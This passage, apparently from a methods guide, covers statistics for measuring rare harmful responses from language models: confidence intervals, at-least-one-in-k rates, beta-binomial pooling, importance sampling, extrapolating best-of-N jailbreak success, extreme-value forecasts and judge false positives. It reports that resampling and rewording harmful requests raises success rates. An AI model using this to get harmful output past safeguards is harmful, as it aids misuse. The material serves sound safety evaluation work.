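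In their paper *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary.

That advice needs adjusting for safety work because the simulation drew true scores evenly from 0 to 1, whereas most harm probabilities are close to zero, where the Wilson interval is less reliable. If a prompt's harm probability is 0.8% and the evaluator draws 20 responses, the Wilson interval contains that value only 85% of the time, because a single harmful response moves its lower limit above 0.8%. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains it 99% of the time, which justifies its extra width for claims about single prompts that rarely fail. In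 Python, SciPy computes the Clopper–Pearson interval with `binomtest(3, 16).proportion_ci(method="exact")`.

### Estimating the at-least-one-in-k rate

An evaluator could estimate the chance of harm in $k$ attempts by substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in the formula $1-(1-p)^k$. This estimate is too low on average because the formula levels off as $p$ grows, so overestimates of $p$ raise the result by less than underestimates lower it. For a prompt with a 5% harm probability, the true chance of harm in ten attempts is 40%, but estimating $p$ from ten responses gives 28% on average.

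The `pass_at_k` formula, which Inspect uses to combine repeated responses, avoids this bias:

$$\hat R_k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Any $k$ of the $n$ responses are independent draws from the model, so the probability that all $k$ are safe is $(1-p)^k$. The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses in the evaluator's data that are entirely safe, so its average over many repetitions of the test is also $(1-p)^k$. When $c = 1$, the estimate is $k/n$, so one harmful response in 20 gives an estimated 50% chance of at least one harmful response in ten attempts. To get the rate for a whole test set, the evaluator averages the estimates over the prompts.

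The estimator works only up to $k = n$, because 20 responses contain no groups of 21. The expected value of any quantity computed from $c$ is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$. Since $(1-p)^k$ has degree $k$, no estimator can be right on average for every $p$ when $k > n$. Going beyond $k = n$ requires an assumption about how harm probabilities vary, which the next section covers.

When $k$ is close to $n$, the estimate for a single prompt is also crude. At $k = n$ it is 1 if any response was harmful and 0 otherwise. Averaging over several hundred prompts smooths this out, but a usable estimate for one prompt requires $n$ well above $k$. As before, an estimate of 0 doesn't rule out harm. A prompt with 20 safe responses gets an estimate of 0 for ten attempts, yet its harm probability could be as high as 13.9% per response, which would mean a 78% chance of harm in ten attempts.

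### Why the average must not be raised to a power

If a report gives only an average harm rate, readers can calculate only an upper bound on the harm rate after retries. For an average of 5%, the rate over ten attempts is at most $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. As the comparison of models A and B showed, the true rate is lower whenever the prompts differ in harm probability.

The beta distribution can be used to calculate by how much. It covers numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1.9$, the mean is 5%, but few prompts are near it. About 69% have a harm probability below 1%, and about 8.5% have one above 20%. This spread is closer to the results of safety tests than a set of prompts with the same harm probability would be.

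Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact at-least-one-in-k rate for such a population. It can be written as a product:

$$R_k = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}$$

For $k = 10$, the factors run from 1.9/2 to 10.9/11 and their product is 0.815, so the rate is about 18.5%. Assuming that every prompt has the average harm probability would give $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, which is more than twice as high. Later attempts add little because most prompts hardly ever fail, and the failures mostly recur on the same few vulnerable prompts.

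Assuming identical prompts also causes errors in the reverse calculation. If 18.5% of prompts produced harm within ten attempts, that assumption would imply a harm rate of 2% per attempt, but the true rate is 5%.

### Using the other prompts to improve each estimate

When an evaluator tests many prompts, the highest estimates of harm probability are partly due to chance. Suppose 100 prompts each have a harm probability of 5%, and the evaluator draws 20 responses to each. There is an 80% chance that at least one prompt will produce four or more harmful responses, giving it an estimated harm probability of 20% or higher. The results from the other 99 prompts are evidence that this estimate is too high.

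The **beta-binomial model** uses that evidence. It assumes that each prompt's harm probability comes from a beta distribution and that its harmful responses then follow the binomial formula. The probability of seeing $c$ harmful responses among $n$ is

$$\Pr(c \mid n, \alpha, \beta) = \binom{n}{c} \frac{B(c+\alpha,\; n-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, available in any statistics package. The evaluator multiplies this probability over all prompts and has software find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the product largest. Prompts can have different values of $n$.

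Feng and colleagues warn against a shortcut, fitting a beta distribution to each prompt's $c/n$, when $n$ is small, because it treats noisy estimates as the true probabilities. With one response per prompt, every estimate would be 0 or 1. In their simulation of the full method with 159 prompts, ten responses per prompt gave much better values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ than five, and 50 did almost as well as 1,000.

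Once the evaluator has the two parameters, each prompt's estimate becomes

$$\frac{\alpha + c}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

This estimate, an example of **partial pooling**, is a weighted average of the prompt's own rate and the mean of the whole set, with more weight on the prompt's own rate as $n$ grows. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes partial pooling as a compromise between analysing every group separately and merging all the data. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1.9$, a prompt whose only response was harmful gets an estimate of 37% instead of 100%. One with 3 harmful responses out of 16 gets 17%, close to its own rate of 19%. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) notes that the amount of adjustment also depends on how much the groups differ. If all the prompts have similar harm rates, the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$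 will be large and every estimate will be close to the common mean.

Pooling can make a result look much more reassuring. In this example, it lowers the upper 95% bound for a prompt with 20 safe responses from 13.9% to about 2.7%. The difference comes entirely from the other prompts and the assumed shape of the distribution. If the prompt is unlike the others, perhaps because it is the only one about a particular weapon, the evaluator should rely only on that prompt's 20 responses. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt independently and leaves pooling to future work.

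To check the fit, the evaluator can compare the number of prompts at each count with the number the model predicts. For 300 prompts with ten responses each, Beta(0.1, 1.9) predicts the following:

| Harmful responses out of 10 | Expected number of prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 244 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 to 9 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.4 |

If 12 prompts produced harmful responses all ten times, the fitted model would have missed a group of consistent failures, like the failing prompts of model B. A mixture of two distributions might then fit better. The fitted model's $R_k$ should also agree with the unbiased estimator, within the margin of error, for every $k$ up to $n$. Another test is to fit the model to half of the responses and predict the counts in the other half. A fitted model describes only one set of prompts at one combination of settings and judge, as Feng and colleagues point out, so a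 new test set needs a new fit.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt

With a budget of 1,000 responses, an evaluator could test 1,000 prompts once or 100 prompts ten times. For an average harm rate over a large population of requests, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the result into two parts. With $N$ prompts and $m$ responses to each,

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{Nm}$$

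$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the harm probabilities across prompts, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single response around its prompt's harm probability. Adding prompts reduces both parts, while adding samples per prompt reduces only the second.

For Beta(0.1, 1.9), $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.0158 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.0317.

| Design | Responses | Standard error |
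|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, once | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 100 prompts, ten times | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 100 prompts, without limit | unlimited | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 prompts, once | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

Spreading the budget over 1,000 prompts halves the error, and no amount of resampling 100 prompts would reduce it as much. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also derives, for a different statistic, that one response per prompt is best when the total number of responses is fixed. The result assumes that new prompts are available for free.

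Often they do cost something, since someone has to write each harmful request and check that answering it would really be harmful. If a new prompt costs as much as $C$ responses, the best number of samples per prompt is

$$m = \sqrt{C \times \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

In the example, the ratio of the variances is 2, so if a prompt costs as much as 50 responses, the evaluator should draw ten responses per prompt. For any beta distribution the ratio equals $\alpha + \beta$, so the evaluator can get it directly from a beta-binomial fit to a pilot run.

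Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of samples needed. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between responses into variation between questions, which resampling can't remove. In his example, setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance that would remain after unlimited resampling. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average. If greedy decoding gave each prompt's more likely outcome, the average harm rate in the beta example would fall from 5% to 2.3%.

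### When more samples per prompt are the better choice

Sometimes the evaluator cares about a particular list of prompts, such as the requests named in a company's policy. If the test includes the whole list, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) covers the intermediate case, where the evaluator draws $M$ items from a benchmark of $N_0$. The between-item part of the variance is multiplied by $1 - M/N_0$, so it disappears when $M = N_0$, leaving only the noise that repeated sampling can reduce.

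*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the idea to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, dividing a budget among questions, prompt wordings and repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the procedure added new wordings only after using all 200 available questions. A safety test might need a different split, which could be calculated the same way from a pilot run.

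Taking more samples per prompt also helps when comparing two models on the same prompts. If both models tend to comply with the same harmful requests, much of the variation between prompts cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but the random variation in each model's responses doesn't. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models on capability benchmarks and found that this sampling noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling.

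Suppose two models each follow the beta example, with a correlation of 0.8 between their harm probabilities on the same prompts. With 300 prompts and one response per prompt from each model, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points. Ten responses per prompt reduce it to 0.65. One response to each of 3,000 prompts would reduce it further, to 0.48, but that small improvement makes writing 2,700 new prompts hard to justify. Wang's results come from maths and coding, so an evaluator should estimate the two sources of noise in a safety pilot before relying on those results.

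Claims about individual prompts require repeated samples. Kher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They estimated a 90% probability that, for at least one request, the model refused less than 2% of the time.

The evaluator can sample some prompts more than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding evaluations in a theory of capability, suggests a small pilot followed by Neyman allocation, which gives each prompt further samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. This has a serious flaw for safety tests, because a prompt with no harmful responses in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no more samples. With five pilot responses per prompt, that would happen to 59% of prompts with a 10% harm probability. The evaluator can avoid this by setting a minimum number of samples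 for every prompt or by using the partially pooled estimates.

After each response, Kher and colleagues sample the prompt they expect to most reduce their uncertainty about how many prompts pass a threshold. This took over 40% fewer responses than equal sampling on two sets of agent tasks. On JailbreakBench, it gave no advantage when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. The model refused most requests almost every time, and confirming that each refusal rate was above 95% took many responses under any sampling plan. At thresholds of 80% or lower, most requests could be confirmed as passing quickly, and the method saved 54% to 84% of the responses. Unlike the ordinary intervals described above, their Bayesian estimates remain valid when earlier results decide what to sample next.

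### Error bars for repeated samples

If an evaluator draws ten responses to each of 100 prompts, many programs will calculate the standard error as though the 1,000 responses were independent. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so they carry less information than responses to different prompts. In the beta example, the programs would give a standard error of 0.7 points when the true figure is 1.4.

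**Clustered standard errors** correct for this. Miller's formula starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of responses in the same cluster:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}(s_{i,g} - \bar s)(s_{j,g} - \bar s)}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of responses, $s_{i,g}$ is the score of response $i$ in cluster $g$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. If responses to one prompt tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When every prompt has the same number of responses, dividing the standard deviation of the per-prompt harm rates by the square root of the number of prompts gives nearly the same standard error.

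The cluster should be the largest group of related responses. If a test set contains five paraphrases of each request, the evaluator should cluster by request, since the paraphrases are likely to succeed or fail together. Miller found clustered errors three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates clustered errors, cites this figure as though it applied to repeated samples of one item. For repeated samples, the ratio of clustered to ordinary errors depends on the number of samples per prompt and how much the prompts differ. It is 2 in the example above.

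Clustered errors rely on the same normal approximation that failed for single prompts, and Bowyer and colleagues found them unreliable with little data. They break down completely when no response is harmful, because the formula then gives zero. The rule of three still works, but the right $n$ depends on the claim. Suppose 300 prompts with 20 responses each produce no harm:

- For the average harm rate over those 300 prompts, the evaluator can count all 6,000 responses, which gives an upper bound of 0.05%.
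- For requests in general, only the 300 prompts count, and the bound is 1%. A model that always fails on 0.9% of requests would have a 7% chance of passing this test, however many times the evaluator repeated each prompt.

### Recovering the usual answer is not the same as finding harm

Larsen's answer to how many samples to draw looks widely applicable. For each of 876 prompts, Larsen treated the most common label among 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B as correct, then measured how often a smaller random selection of those responses had the same majority label. The selections mixed all four temperatures. The last column below adds a different calculation, the chance that the selection includes the harmful response when exactly one of the 20 is harmful.

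| Responses drawn | Agreement with the majority label | Chance of including a single harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 15% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

Agreement for 20 responses is 100% by construction, because they are the whole set. The figure for ten is probably inflated too, since those ten make up half of the set they are compared with. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, one response agreed with the majority of five 90.3% of the time and three agreed 94.8% of the time.

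Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Those numbers suit an evaluator who wants to know how a model usually responds. If one of a prompt's 20 responses is harmful, most of any three responses chosen from them will be safe, matching the majority of the full set. Every such selection therefore counts as agreeing with the full set, even though 85% of them don't include the harmful response.

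An evaluator can use the rule of three in reverse to choose a sample size. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, the number of samples needed is about 3 divided by the harm probability, or 59 for a prompt that fails 5% of the time and 299 for one that fails 1% of the time. In the shorter account of his work, Broadwater plans 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, reasoning that failures appear sooner at higher temperatures. But if the harm probability is 1%, 20 responses have only an 18% chance of including a harmful one, whatever the temperature, and the 100 responses at temperature 0 will mostly repeat one another. An evaluator with the same budget would learn more by moving most of the temperature 0 samples to the higher temperatures.

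## Estimating harm too rare to see in a few samples

A prompt that yields a harmful response once in 10,000 times will almost always look safe in a test with 20 samples, or even 300. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plain harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five chat models and drew 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1.0, plus one greedy response for comparison. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

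| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen get the same score under greedy decoding, five requests out of 313, so that score doesn't show that their ranking changes at about 1,000 samples per request. The change suggests that Llama's harmful responses are spread more thinly over more requests, as with model A. Some requests may count as answered only because the judge mislabelled a safe response, since even rare false positives add up over 10,000 samples.

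The test took more than 15 million responses, but its estimates for single requests are still rough. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. One harmful response in 10,000 gives an interval from 0.0003% to 0.06%, so the upper limit is about 200 times the lower one.

### Importance sampling

**Importance sampling** estimates a rare event by drawing from a distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues apply it to one prompt at a time:

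1. Draw $k$ responses from a proposal model, which is a version of the model under test (the target) shifted towards harmful output.
2. Have the judge label each response.
3. For each harmful response, compute its probability under the target and under the proposal, and divide the first by the second. The result is the response's weight.
4. Add up the weights and divide by $k$. Safe responses add nothing to the sum but still count in $k$.

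In symbols, with $p$ for the target, $q$ for the proposal, $c$ for the prompt and $h$ for the judge's label,

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i; c)$$

If the proposal produces a harmful response 1,000 times as often as the target does, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. This weighting makes the estimate right on average, provided the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can.

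Suppose that a target can give only two harmful answers to a prompt, A and B, and that its harm probability is 0.02%.

| Response | Target | Proposal | Weight | Expected number in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.015% | 15% | 0.001 | 15 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.005% | 25% | 0.0002 | 25 |
| Any safe response | 99.98% | 60% | not needed | 60 |

With the expected counts, the estimate is (15 × 0.001 + 25 × 0.0002) / 100 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, which is the correct value. Its standard error is about 17% of that value. Direct sampling from the target would need roughly 167,000 responses to be as precise, and 100 direct samples would have a 98% chance of containing no harmful responses.

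### Why a poor proposal gives a wrong answer

A proposal that often produces harm can still be useless if it rarely produces the harmful answer that the model being evaluated is most likely to give. Suppose another proposal gives answer B 40% of the time but answer A only 0.05% of the time. The weight of B is now 0.000125 and that of A is 0.3. In 95% of runs of 100 draws, A never appears, and the estimate is near 0.005%, a quarter of the true value. In most of the other runs, A appears once, and the estimate jumps to about 0.3%, which is 15 times too high. These errors cancel when averaged over many runs, but an evaluator has only one run to estimate from.

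The usual error bar does not reflect this underestimate. In a run without A, all the harmful responses have equal weights, so the calculated standard error is only about 0.0006 percentage points. The evaluator would report a seemingly precise figure that is a quarter of the true value.

An ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the harm probability, and one draw would be enough. Building this proposal requires already knowing the harm probability, so Angell and colleagues used 10% of the requests to search a family of proposals for the one closest to it. A stronger shift towards harm produced more harmful responses but also moved the proposal further from the target, which increased the variance. The proposal chosen by the search had the smallest error for every target model they compared.

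Long responses make the mismatch worse because the weight is a product over all tokens. If the proposal makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more probable than the target does, it makes the whole response about 17,000 times more probable.

The target probabilities must also be computed with the decoding settings under test. For example, estimating the probability of harm at temperature 0.7 requires token probabilities computed at temperature 0.7, with any truncation applied. Truncating the proposal is riskier because it may remove harmful responses that the target can still give. The estimate will then be too low, no matter how many samples the evaluator draws.

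Importance sampling requires access to the target's token probabilities, and the method Angell and colleagues used to build their proposals also requires the model's parameters. A developer can use importance sampling on its own model, and anyone can use it on an open-weight model, but an outside evaluator with only a chat interface can't.

### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched their 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate harm probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling with 500 samples also found more requests with some chance of harm than direct sampling did with 1,000. Computing time falls by somewhat less than the number of samples, because the target has to score every response the proposal generates.

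They also tested the method on flattering agreement with the user and on invented facts. With 20 leading questions for each behaviour, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest harm. The comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful response in 10,000 direct samples, which is about 82% of requests for Olmo 3 7B. The reference values for the remaining requests are noisy. At a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, the reference samples contain one harmful response on average, which is too few to check an estimate closely. A request with a harm probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing harm in 10,000 samples, and if it does, its reference value will be at least ten times too high.

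Some estimates are far too small to check. For one request, the estimated probability of harm was about 5 in a trillion with Phi-4 and exactly zero with Qwen. Softmax sampling gives every response some probability, so the zero means only that the proposal produced no harmful response either.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already identified this weakness. Theirs is one of the studies that began the work on rare outputs. The model decodes greedily, so chance enters only through the prompts, which are random strings of tokens, and the study estimates how often a particular next token comes out. They used small models with one to four layers and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random prompts, then allowed each estimation method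 65,536 runs of the model.

Importance sampling was the most accurate method tested, but it needs to find prompts that produce the rare token, and it is likely to return zero when that search fails. The alternative fits a distribution to the model's internal values or token scores on ordinary prompts and extends it to the rare case, so it needs no example of the rare output. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

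### Small rewordings move the estimate by orders of magnitude

A precise harm probability for one prompt applies only to that wording. Angell and colleagues asked another language model, Grok-3, to rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests about biological hazards, which left 309. The researchers then estimated the harm probability of every rewrite. The table shows a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

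| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours overestimates, so Angell and colleagues checked the chosen rewrites by direct sampling. For each request in a subset of 100, they drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to the worst rewrite. The share of requests with at least one response judged harmful rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. The effect is real, but these figures compare the original with the worst of 25 rewrites, and a single rewording will usually change less.

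Some rewrites also altered the request. In one original, a customer wants to trick a shop into giving a refund, but the rewrite asks only for help getting the refund. A model that refuses the original and answers the rewrite may be doing so because the rewrite is a milder request. Even so, an evaluator who plans to draw thousands of samples for one wording would probably learn more by using some of them to test other wordings.

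### Predicting the result of more attempts

Importance sampling still needs hundreds of samples for each prompt. If the evaluator wants only the at-least-one-in-k rate for the whole test set, a fitted distribution of harm probabilities can extend a modest test to a larger $k$. Feng and colleagues call their version SABER. It starts from the beta-binomial fit, which gives the parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $k$, the at-least-one-in-k rate is then approximately

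$$R_k \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of prompts that are still safe after $k$ attempts shrinks as a power of $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the speed. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by 0.79 if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and by 0.32 if it is 0.5. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ means fast growth, but their formula gives the opposite.

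The version they prefer starts from the rate $R_n$ that the evaluator has measured with $n$ responses per prompt:

$$\hat R_k = 1 - (1 - R_n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

In the previous section's Beta(0.1, 1.9) example, the rate after 100 attempts is 34.5%. The formula predicts 1 − 0.655 × 0.1^0.1, or 48.0%, after 1,000 attempts, and the exact value is 47.9%. That section's biased shortcut, which substitutes each prompt's $c/n$ for $p$, would predict only about 34.5%, because it sets $p$ to 0 for any prompt with 100 safe responses.

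Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 HarmBench requests. To establish the true rates, they made 10,000 attempts per request with each of the 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. With only 80 or 40 of the requests, the average error was still about 2 to 3 points.

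That average makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because in six of the 12 combinations the true rate was above 97%, which left little room for error. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points, and the largest miss was a prediction of 82.5% where the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety forecast.

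Evaluators can also use the formula to estimate how many attempts would reach a given rate, but the result can be very sensitive to $\alpha$. In the beta example, reaching 50% takes about 1,500 attempts. An evaluator who estimated $\alpha$ as 0.12 instead of 0.10 would get about 950, and one who estimated it as 0.08 would get about 2,900.

Microsoft's *SABER* is a public Python package for these calculations. Feng and colleagues' confidence interval for the preferred formula accounts for uncertainty in $\alpha$ but treats $R_n$ as exact. An evaluator can account for uncertainty in both by resampling the prompts with replacement several hundred times, repeating the whole calculation each time and reporting the spread of the results. *Efficient Prediction of pass@𝑘 Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also extrapolates from a beta-binomial model but directs more of the sampling budget to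 the hardest problems, which in a safety test would be the prompts that rarely yield harm.

### When the fitted curve is wrong beyond the data

Extrapolation assumes that the beta distribution also describes prompts whose harm is too rare to have appeared yet. In Feng and colleagues' checks, the beta distribution clearly fitted nine of the 12 combinations. Their formula also implies that every prompt eventually fails, but truncation or a filter could make harm impossible for some prompts. To allow for this, they add a share $\pi$ of prompts that never fail, so the rate levels off at $1-\pi$.

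A modest test may be unable to distinguish, for example, the usual Beta(0.1, 1.9) population from one in which 60% of prompts never fail and the rest follow Beta(0.37, 2.59).

| Attempts | Every prompt can fail | 60% never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 34.5% | 30.2% |
| 1,000 | 47.9% | 35.8% |
| 10,000 | 58.6% | 38.2% |

With ten responses to each of 300 prompts, the expected number of prompts with any given count of harmful responses, from 0 to 10, differs by fewer than two between the populations. Both would pass the same checks of fit, but their forecasts for 10,000 attempts differ by 20 points. Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* likewise relates growth at large $k$ to the edge of the distribution, and shows that adversarial wording can shift that edge.

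The evaluator can resolve this by sampling further on part of the test set. At 1,000 attempts per prompt, the two populations differ by 12 points, and a random sample of 100 prompts would estimate the rate with a standard error of about 5 points. The evaluator can stop sampling each prompt at its first harmful response, because this check only records whether a prompt produces one.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

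A deployed model also receives far more prompts than any test set contains. Jones and colleagues forecast $Q(N)$, the harm probability that one prompt in $N$ reaches or exceeds, for $N$ larger than the test set. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

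They first convert each harm probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the small values. Under the Gumbel assumption, the highest scores fall on a straight line against the logarithm of $N$:

$$\log\frac{1}{N} = a\,\psi_N + b$$

Here $\psi_N$ is the score that one prompt in $N$ reaches. The evaluator fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set, extends the line to a larger $N$, and converts the result back to a probability with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

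Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts puts $Q(100)$ at 1% and $Q(1{,}000)$ at 5%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 4.61 and 3.00, so the tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the logarithm by 0.65. Extending the straight line multiplies the logarithm by 0.65 again at each further tenfold step. This gives 1.95 for 10,000 prompts, a harm probability of 14%, and 1.27 for 100,000 prompts, or 28%. The forecast depends heavily on the slope. The probability for 100,000 prompts would be 18% if $\psi$ rose a third more slowly with each step, and 39% if it rose a third faster.

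Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

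A simpler method, which fits one bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value forecasts. The difference was larger for the share of queries whose harm probability exceeds a threshold that no test query had reached. The extreme-value forecasts of that share had an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the bell curve.

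To save computing time, Jones and colleagues ran most of these tests using the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, as a proxy for harm. This misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 responses per query and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

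Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any response the judge labels harmful. They put 30% of their 7,725 rewrites in a test set and predicted the worst harm probability among the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that $n$ new prompts include at least one above $\tau$ is

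$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 2 of 2,000 test prompts have a harm probability above 50%, the chance that 1,000 new prompts will include at least one like them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The predictions agreed well with the remaining 70% of the data. But the split was random, and if Angell and colleagues divided individual rewrites, as their description suggests, almost every request had versions on both sides. In that case, the test shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, but new topics would be harder. Because the formula uses the observed shares without a fitted tail, it gives a zero chance of anything worse than the worst prompt in the test set.

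### Attempts and prompts outside the test

All the forecasts for repeated attempts, like the at-least-one-in-k formula, assume that a user resends the same prompt in fresh conversations. If a service suspends accounts after a few harmful requests, a user may not get enough attempts to reach the forecast rate. Someone who studies each refusal and rewords the request may pass that rate in fewer attempts.

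Forecasts for new prompts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same population. Jones and colleagues drew both from one source and didn't test what happens when the sources differ. If one real request in 5,000 concerns a subject that the test set omits, the ten highest scores contain no information about it, and a good straight-line fit won't reveal the gap. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They suggest building the test set from past queries or a small trial release, then tracking the highest harm probability in live traffic and refitting the line as new prompts arrive.

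## Correcting for a judge whose errors add up over many samples

When an evaluator draws 10,000 responses to a prompt, the model has 10,000 chances to produce something harmful, but the judge also has almost as many chances to mistake a safe response for a harmful one. One such mistake is enough to make the prompt count as answered under the at-least-one-in-k rate. A judge that works well with one response per prompt can therefore be useless when the evaluator samples each prompt a thousand times.

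### How false positives add up

Suppose a model never produces harm, and the judge wrongly flags a safe response (labels it harmful) with probability $a$, its false positive rate. If the errors are independent, the judge labels all $k$ responses to a prompt correctly with probability $(1-a)^k$. The share of prompts that it flags at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

| False positive rate | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
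|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

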